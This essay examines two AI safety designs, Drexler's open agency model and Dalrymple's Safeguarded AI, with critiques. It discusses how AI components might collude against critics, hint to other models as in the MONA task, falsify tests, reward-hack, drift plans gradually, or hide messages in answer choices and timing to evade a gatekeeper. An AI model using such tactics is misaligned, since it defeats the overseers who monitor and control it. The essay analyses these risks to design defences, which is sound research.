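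The protection therefore has to come from how the systems and people are organized. A harmful plan would cause damage only if the critics missed the harm, the managers chose the plan, and other systems carried it out. Work also proceeds in small steps, so if the trouble shows up during the ground survey, the company may have spent $200,000 instead of $200 million. Drexler hopes that alignment techniques which usually work will be good enough in a structure that tolerates some failures. The managers' choice adds more protection the better they judge plans, and the studies of human reviewers give reason to doubt that they will judge them well.

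### Whether the components would collude

All this fails if the critics side with the planner. Drexler first answered that worry in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and he adapted the answer in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He looks for conditions under which collusion would be a losing strategy even for a superintelligent system that cared only about itself. He lists six that make collusion easier, the six opposite conditions, and a design choice that tends to produce each of the opposites:

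| Collusion is easier if | It is harder if | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to | Have several systems propose answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Use varied critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| The systems have similar histories and aims | They differ | Give proposers and critics opposed objectives |
| Any two can communicate | Information flows through few channels | Connect components only where the work requires it |
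| They decide repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decides once and sees little | Use fixed models that carry no history between problems |
| All of them know these circumstances | They lack that knowledge | Train each on what its task requires |

Developers have ordinary reasons to make most of these choices. A company that wants good, reliable answers will ask several systems anyway and look for critics that make different mistakes.

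The argument depends heavily on the systems being different. Suppose each of twenty critics would go along with a particular deception nine times in ten. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If they are copies of one model that receive the same input and respond alike, the chance is still 90%. Giving the copies different prompts would help, but nobody could predict how much from the design.

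Drexler concludes that collusion isn't inevitable, which requires only that some arrangements resist it. Yudkowsky's example of two AGIs sharing the gains from a dishonest design doesn't refute this, since two systems that can predict each other and strike a deal meet most of the conditions in the table's first column. The example does show that different goals aren't enough to prevent collusion, because two systems with unrelated goals can both gain from a deal. An effective critic therefore needs something to gain by exposing the planner.

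A harder question, it seems to me worth separating out, is whether the argument covers the factory.

Drexler's argument about collusion was written for systems that answer questions, and in 2025 he added that the answers may include plans. Answering a question can be a single decision with no history. During a three-year project to build a factory, however, the same contractors and monitors see one another's reports every month. Drexler lists repeated dealings with visible actions among the conditions that make collusion easier. Using models that stay fixed during the project would help, but the project's records would still carry its history from one month to the next.

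In the version of the MONA loan task with a frozen second model, nobody had trained that model to cooperate, but the first model learned to send it hints because its own reward depended on what the second one did. Similarly, a planning model that developers reward whenever the finished factory does well could learn to pass hints to the systems that build the factory. Rewarding each role separately would remove that incentive, so the safety of an open agency depends on how developers train its parts as well as on how they connect them.

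### Bounded tasks and drives

Drexler's second main argument is that the components would have little reason to seek power. The usual argument that they would, called instrumental convergence, is that whatever its final goal, a system can probably achieve more of it by acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. *Framework* accepts that this reasoning is often correct for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, but denies that a capable system must do so. Animals evolved to preserve themselves because those that didn't left no descendants, whereas developers select models for how well they do tasks, and the training objective doesn't include a model's survival.

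A bounded task also gives a system reason to limit the resources it uses. If a system has six weeks and $3 million to lay the foundations, extra concrete is useless once the foundations are finished, and doing the job well means spending less of the money.

This argument is persuasive about the goals a system would have after its task ends, but less persuasive about what it might do during the task. The model that tried to get into the AI Security Institute's evaluation systems was working on a narrow task with stated rules. Similarly, a foundation-laying system about to miss its deadline could falsify a test of the concrete. Drexler lists reward hacking and deceptive alignment (behaving well only while that serves some other aim) among the remaining risks, and regards them as problems for engineering and governance.

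Competition might also create pressures that don't arise within any single task. One commenter on Drexler's post saw "immense optimization pressure" for larger budgets, even if every component was mostly aligned. Human contractors sometimes win work with a low bid and ask for more money later, and a selection process that rewarded this habit in AI systems would spread it. Another commenter replied that there is enormous pressure in the other direction, because every deception leaves a record and people will stop using a model they catch. That threat would deter a system with the goal of staying in use. On Drexler's account, most systems wouldn't have that goal, but they would also lack one common motive for deception. A system that has some other goal in the world but is indifferent to its own future is a harder case, because it could have a motive to deceive and the threat wouldn't deter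 it.

### Deceptive plans and drifting systems

A critical commenter on the 2023 post argued that Drexler had made the single agent look worse than necessary. Developers could require a single agent to write out its plans too, and could give it a deadline and a budget. The commenter also thought a written plan was insufficient under either design. Someone would have to examine the model's activations while it wrote the plan to gain some assurance that the plan was not deceptive.

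Drexler's emphasis on the proposal suggests a partial answer. The managers need to know what the plan would do, and they can often judge that without knowing why a model proposed it. If a plan for a battery factory includes a laboratory for dangerous viruses, they can reject it for that reason alone. This works less well when the plan doesn't show a harmful effect, for example when its choice of control software would leave the factory open to attack. Critics need as much knowledge as the planner to catch such effects. Examining the model's activations might expose a deceptive plan, but it can't yet rule one out.

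The same commenter objected that a system can drift in a bad direction even if all its parts are well-behaved, just as a company of decent people can do harm that none of them wanted. The commenter added that the goals of composite systems can be notoriously hard to change, citing corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies.

The revision step shows how drift could happen. Suppose the managers review the factory plan every quarter, and each time the planning models propose letting it discharge 3% more waste water than the last version allowed. A critic that compares each version with the one before finds a small change with a reasonable explanation. After twelve reviews, the permitted discharge is about 1.43 times the original (1.03¹²), though no component has given false information or exceeded its authority. A critic that compared every version with the first would catch this particular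 problem, so the objection isn't fatal, but someone has to think of assigning that job. Drexler's reliance on human institutions both helps and weakens his case here, since they have had centuries to find remedies for drift and still suffer from it.

### How much a choice conveys

Another commenter doubted that generating many proposals and selecting one provides much of the open agency model's value, because the selection adds so little information. Choosing one of *N* equally likely options conveys log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. People have to read and think about each proposal, so it is hard to imagine them considering more than about four billion, or 2³². Choosing among that many conveys about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a plan for anything advanced runs to kilobytes at least. If the plan is four kilobytes long, the choice determines at most about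 one part in a thousand of it, and the planning models fill in the rest.

Four billion is a very generous figure, since one person reading nonstop at a minute per plan would need about 7,600 years to read that many. Choosing one of the forty factory plans conveys 5.3 bits.

The commenter suggested replacing selection with repeated feedback. The models write two proposals, a person says which is better, and the models use the answer to write the next two. Each comparison provides up to one bit, and provides a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. With four billion proposals, the person makes two billion comparisons and provides up to two billion bits, compared with 32 bits from selecting one proposal. With forty proposals the gain is much smaller, at most 20 bits compared with 5.3.

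The calculation is sound, but the number of bits in a choice doesn't measure its importance. Whether to build on the flood plain is a single yes-or-no question, and it may matter more to the company than everything else in the plan. Most of the remaining detail follows from engineering and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The managers also give written instructions before they choose, and a page of these contains some 3,000 bits, by a common estimate of about one bit per character of English. The open agency already includes feedback, because the managers revise the plan as results come in.

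The objection does show that selection is a weak defence against a fault that all the proposals share. If all forty plans rely on the same vulnerable control software, choosing among them won't remove the vulnerability. Feedback could, if somebody noticed the fault. But the commenter's calculation leaves out a risk, which is that two billion bits of feedback about what a reviewer prefers also contain information about what gets past that reviewer. If developers train the planning models on this feedback, they recreate the incentive to write plans that look good. Using it only in the prompts for one project would limit the damage.

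### Compound systems in use

*Framework* reports that AI systems made of several components have become dominant since Drexler began the series of articles it summarises, and treats this as a sign that development is moving towards his model. It cites a 2024 observation from Berkeley AI Research that compound systems were increasingly producing the best results. This is decent evidence that dividing the work is practical, but weak evidence about safety, because developers adopt these systems for performance and may leave out the rival critics and the human choice.

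The systems described in earlier sections give mixed evidence on whether separate roles catch ordinary errors. PDDLCoder's reviewer, which could not see the formal model, caught a rule missing from it, which supports Drexler's view that critics should have different information. The travel-booking planner, however, depended on a second agent's reports, which could be wrong. In NASA's Remote Agent, separating the planner from the executive did not prevent the deadlock, but people on the ground noticed the stall and stepped in, which is roughly how oversight in an open agency is meant to work.

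None of these systems had components capable of planning a deception together, so they can't settle the argument about collusion.

The model also might not survive competition. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher quoted in *Open Thread 208* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects advanced AI to be unified, whereas Drexler expects it to be modular. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will be both more intelligent and better at acting than systems that leave the acting to people, so those who use agents will outcompete those who don't. Drexler replies, in effect, that large projects need separate planning, management and auditing anyway, and that merging them into one opaque process would be expensive. His model does use agents for individual tasks, which weakens the objection, but the managers still have to read and choose.

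A commenter on Drexler's post asked whether an open agency could act fast enough to stop a hostile AI. A defender of the model answered that it could run in real time, using perhaps 10 to 20 times as much computing power, because AI systems could evaluate plans by checking them against a model of people's preferences. That would solve the speed problem by no longer having people choose the plan.

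## Safeguarded AI and its formal gatekeeper

In Drexler's open agency, a plan goes ahead if the critics find nothing seriously wrong with it and people choose it. David Dalrymple, a researcher also known as "davidad", wanted a proof as well. In 2022 he proposed the Open Agency Architecture, which took its name and many of its broad ideas from Drexler. As Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, AI systems of nearly human ability would help people write a mathematical model of the world, from chemistry upwards. People would check the model line by line and list the outcomes to avoid. An AI system would then look for a strategy inside the model, and people would use it only after a program had proved that it was very likely to avoid those outcomes.

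The list of outcomes didn't have to capture everything people value. Dalrymple's analogy was that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Building the model would be harder. Kolly and Segerie thought it would be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, though Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

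The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, made Dalrymple the director of a programme based on these ideas, which now has a budget of £59 million. His plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), replaced the single model of everything with a separate model for each application, such as an electricity grid or a clinical trial. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within a specification that people had agreed on.

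*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the wider family of such designs Guaranteed Safe AI and defined it by three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The paper notes that a classical planner can already do this if its goal includes the safety requirements, but only in a world without chance where every fact is either true or false.

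### From a model to a running controller

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI system to control the batteries on its grid. In Dalrymple's workflow, the project would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers and language models write a mathematical model of the grid, including how demand varies, how often lines fail and how fast the batteries charge. Human experts audit it.
2. The company and the people it serves agree on a specification, such as a limit on the probability that the controller injures someone.
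3. Developers turn a powerful AI model into a controller, in a form that is easier to verify.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model. It writes the proof out as a certificate.
5. A small program, itself proved correct, checks the certificate. If the check fails, the controller doesn't run.
6. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares sensor readings with the model. If it sees something that the model did not allow, a simpler backup controller takes over.

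Like the certificates for planning tasks that have no solution, this one should be much easier to check than to find. One type of certificate that Dalrymple hoped to use, called a supermartingale, can prove a limit on a probability. Suppose a battery is 95% full after a fault. Each minute its charge rises or falls by one percentage point, with equal probability, until the battery is either full, which ends the emergency, or empty, which causes a blackout. The certificate is a function of the charge:

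*V* = 1 − charge

The checker has to confirm that *V* is never negative, that it equals 1 in a blackout, and that its average value a minute from now is never higher than its value now. Since *V* starts at 0.05 and its average can't rise, the checker can verify without simulating any emergencies that the probability of a blackout is at most 5%.

Nobody could write such a function by hand for a whole grid, but an AI system could learn one. The checker would still have to confirm the third property for every state of the grid, which can be hard if the function is a large neural network.

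The backup controller can make the proof easier by removing the need to prove that the main controller is safe for ever. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes one such arrangement in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A program looks about two steps ahead and checks whether the backup could still bring the grid back to safety from there. If it couldn't, the backup takes over at the next step, while there is still time.

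### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's own example of a specification limits the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For the grid, it might be

P(injured with the controller acting, but uninjured if it had done nothing) ≤ 0.0005

Imagine 10,000 equally likely futures for one resident, each with its own weather and equipment failures. The model works out every future twice, once with the controller acting and once without:

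| | Uninjured with the controller | Injured with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Uninjured if it does nothing | 9,890 | 10 |
| Injured if it does nothing | 70 | 30 |

The controller cuts the resident's risk of injury from 1% to 0.4% but fails the specification, which counts the injuries it causes and not the 70 it prevents. It causes an injury in ten futures, a probability of 0.001, which is twice the limit. People who want the fewest injuries overall would need a different specification.

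Someone also has to define "doing nothing". If it means that the present operators keep control of the batteries, the controller is compared with today's grid. If nobody controls the batteries, the resident might be injured in 1,000 futures anyway, and the specification would not cover anything the controller did to the resident in those futures.

Some unknowns have no sensible probability, such as how many people will turn on electric heaters in record cold. The model can then allow every number from none to all, and the proof has to hold for each of them. If the probability of causing an injury is 0.0001 at one end of the range and 0.0008 at the other, the controller fails because the higher probability exceeds the limit.

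The model itself may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula that accounts for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a controller that provably meets its specification for *n* steps in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose a step is five minutes and ε is one in ten thousand. The formula gives about 97% over a day (288 steps), but only about one in 37,000 over a year, which is too low to be a useful guarantee. The true probability could be much higher, because many errors in a model are harmless, but the proof doesn't show that. This is one reason to approve a controller for a short period and then verify it again.

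### The four conditions and the gatekeeper

Safeguarded AI recreates three of the four conditions on a larger scale. Its world model is meant to be readable, although it includes probabilities, continuous quantities and physical processes that basic PDDL leaves out. People are too complicated to describe accurately in a readable model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving safety for all of them.

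It is uncertain how readable the result would be. Dalrymple's plan accepted several levels of world model. One requires experts to audit the whole model, but the lowest requires only a test of whether a learned model gives enough weight to established scientific theories. The mathematics is also difficult. One of its sources is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of uncertainty for cases where exact probabilities are unavailable. Kolly and Segerie report that Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, claimed only three people in the world fully understood her main series of articles on it. The programme aimed to hide most of the mathematics behind software that an ordinary engineer could use.

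The controller can only set the quantities that its developers connect it to, such as how fast each battery charges, and the model predicts what each setting does. An AI system that produces a design or a document instead could hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. Choosing one of 1,000 answers that all pass the check can convey about ten bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit per request. A thousand requests could still convey a thousand bits, and a commenter on Ammann's article noted that the time an answer takes could also carry information.

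A proof checker can check each plan through its certificate. The checker can be a few hundred lines long, and it doesn't matter whether a student, a language model or a hostile superintelligence wrote the proof. The design tries to make the fourth condition unnecessary this way, since nobody has to trust the planner or follow its reasoning, even if it is far more capable than its users.

The planner's capability still matters in two ways. An AI system searching for a profitable controller will tend to find errors in the model that make dangerous controllers look safe, and a better search finds more of them. AI systems also help write the model and the specification. Ammann's 2026 thesis for the programme, also called *Safeguarded AI*, acknowledges that as proof-writing expands, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, so people have to audit these with particular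 care. Ammann wants AI systems to help by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases, but opposes leaving the modelling entirely to them, since a mistaken or scheming system could introduce an error that the proof depends on.

That would be hard for the auditors, because a model of a national grid would be far longer than the PDDL files in which a missing precondition is already easy to overlook.

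### Causes that the model leaves out

The main objection is that no model of an open world can include everything that matters. Commenters on the Open Agency Architecture used unknown software flaws as an example. Suppose the grid model assumes that the computer in each battery runs its program correctly. If the computer has an undiscovered flaw, an attacker could use it to make the computer do something the model rules out. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover the attack.

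Ammann answers that a model can be inexact as long as it over-approximates, meaning that it allows everything that could really happen and perhaps more. For example, a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. The model could allow the flawed computer to send any command at any moment. A proof in that model covers every flaw in the computer's software, including those nobody has found.

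The drawback is that fewer controllers pass. If a bad command can set a battery on fire, no controller is safe in this model, and the company has to change the grid itself. It could add a fuse that limits the current whatever the computer does, or replace the software with a version proved correct. One critic of the plan understood Dalrymple to require proofs for everything on the computer.

Ammann's example from biology has a similar drawback. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, a program could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. The program wouldn't have to predict how ill anyone would get, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

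Over-approximation works for a component that the model includes but describes loosely, not for one that nobody thought of. If an overheated battery could damage a gas pipe that isn't in the model, widening the range of battery temperatures won't add the pipe. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the mathematics doesn't solve this problem of unknown unknowns. A model that allowed anything to happen would cover the pipe, but no controller could pass, so a useful model has to rule some things out, and its authors have to be right that those things can't happen.

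The monitor could catch the problem if a sensor measured something relevant and the backup had time to act, but a grid's meters might show nothing unusual until the pipe failed.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and a PDDL file had much the same advantage. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous would show that accurate models are possible. But that model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can read.

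### Dickson's critique

In the best-known critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world are out of reach in the near term for the threats that matter most. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered errors in the code, but it did not guarantee the landing itself or rule out a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so on those figures perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

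Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless. A proof might require simulating years in the life of a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The simulation would also need detailed initial measurements of the body.

Dickson thought that the advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't rely on that, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Ammann added that a model that predicts only ranges doesn't need complete measurements. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 framework, said that he had never proposed to work out which DNA sequences were safe. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesis machine could make only those sequences.

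That answers the objection for a machine with an approved list. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI system that would judge whether the risk from any sequence is below a limit, and Dickson's doubts about modelling apply almost fully to that system.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that their machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the 2026 thesis still lists the question as an open problem.

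Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar case, likes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can be both sound and useful. He also complained that advocates defend the approach's feasibility only in well-understood, closed domains, but defend its importance by saying that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees.

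This second complaint is harder to answer. Ammann says that the approach suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains, but not chatbots. Yet AI systems that write to people are a large part of what anyone would want a gatekeeper for. Ammann argues that the approach is important because many narrow applications could together protect the infrastructure that a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, would attack.

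### The move to cybersecurity

Dalrymple originally also hoped that, if the programme showed that AI inside gatekeepers could be profitable, rival developers and governments might agree to use superhuman AI only this way until the world had defences against AI systems that escaped control. He estimated that this route would have to take less than 15 years and capture more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

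The programme changed direction in November 2025. Shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the £18 million it had set aside for one organisation to train AI systems for the workflow. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that many of the abilities he wanted to fund would probably arrive anyway, and that more likely than not, no applicant would have been chosen.

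Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs fairly soon, but thought only a superintelligence would be able to help with modelling and specification, if AI ever could. Ammann and Dalrymple now assume in their plans that AI systems will do much of the proving. The programme's remaining difficulties are largely the ones Dickson considered hardest.

In a thesis from May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made society's resilience the new priority, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

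Software is better suited to proofs than most of the physical world, because a programming language can have exact rules. People who model software still have to state what an attacker can do, and they may forget something, but there is less for them to miss. In an American military research programme called HACMS, formally verified components, including an operating-system core named seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Such proofs used to take so much skilled labour that they were practical only for small programs, but AI could change this.

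A gatekeeper restricts what a powerful AI system can do, whereas the new work on verified software makes particular targets harder for people or AI systems to attack. Verified software does not restrict an AI system that acts through other channels, for instance by persuading the grid's operators to do something dangerous.

ARIA has not yet reported any results from the applications. Its list of funded work includes 22 theory projects, mostly on the mathematics of models and proofs. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles, with a separate team attacking what they produce. It also says there that it will name the winners of an earlier cybersecurity call "in the coming months".

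Even sympathetic readers have worried about the lack of working examples. Looking back on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, one of its two authors said the absence of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending such designs to policymakers. He had hoped to see at least a version for a simple video game. Another commenter doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory this way, and suggested starting with small prototypes that test the weakest assumptions. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
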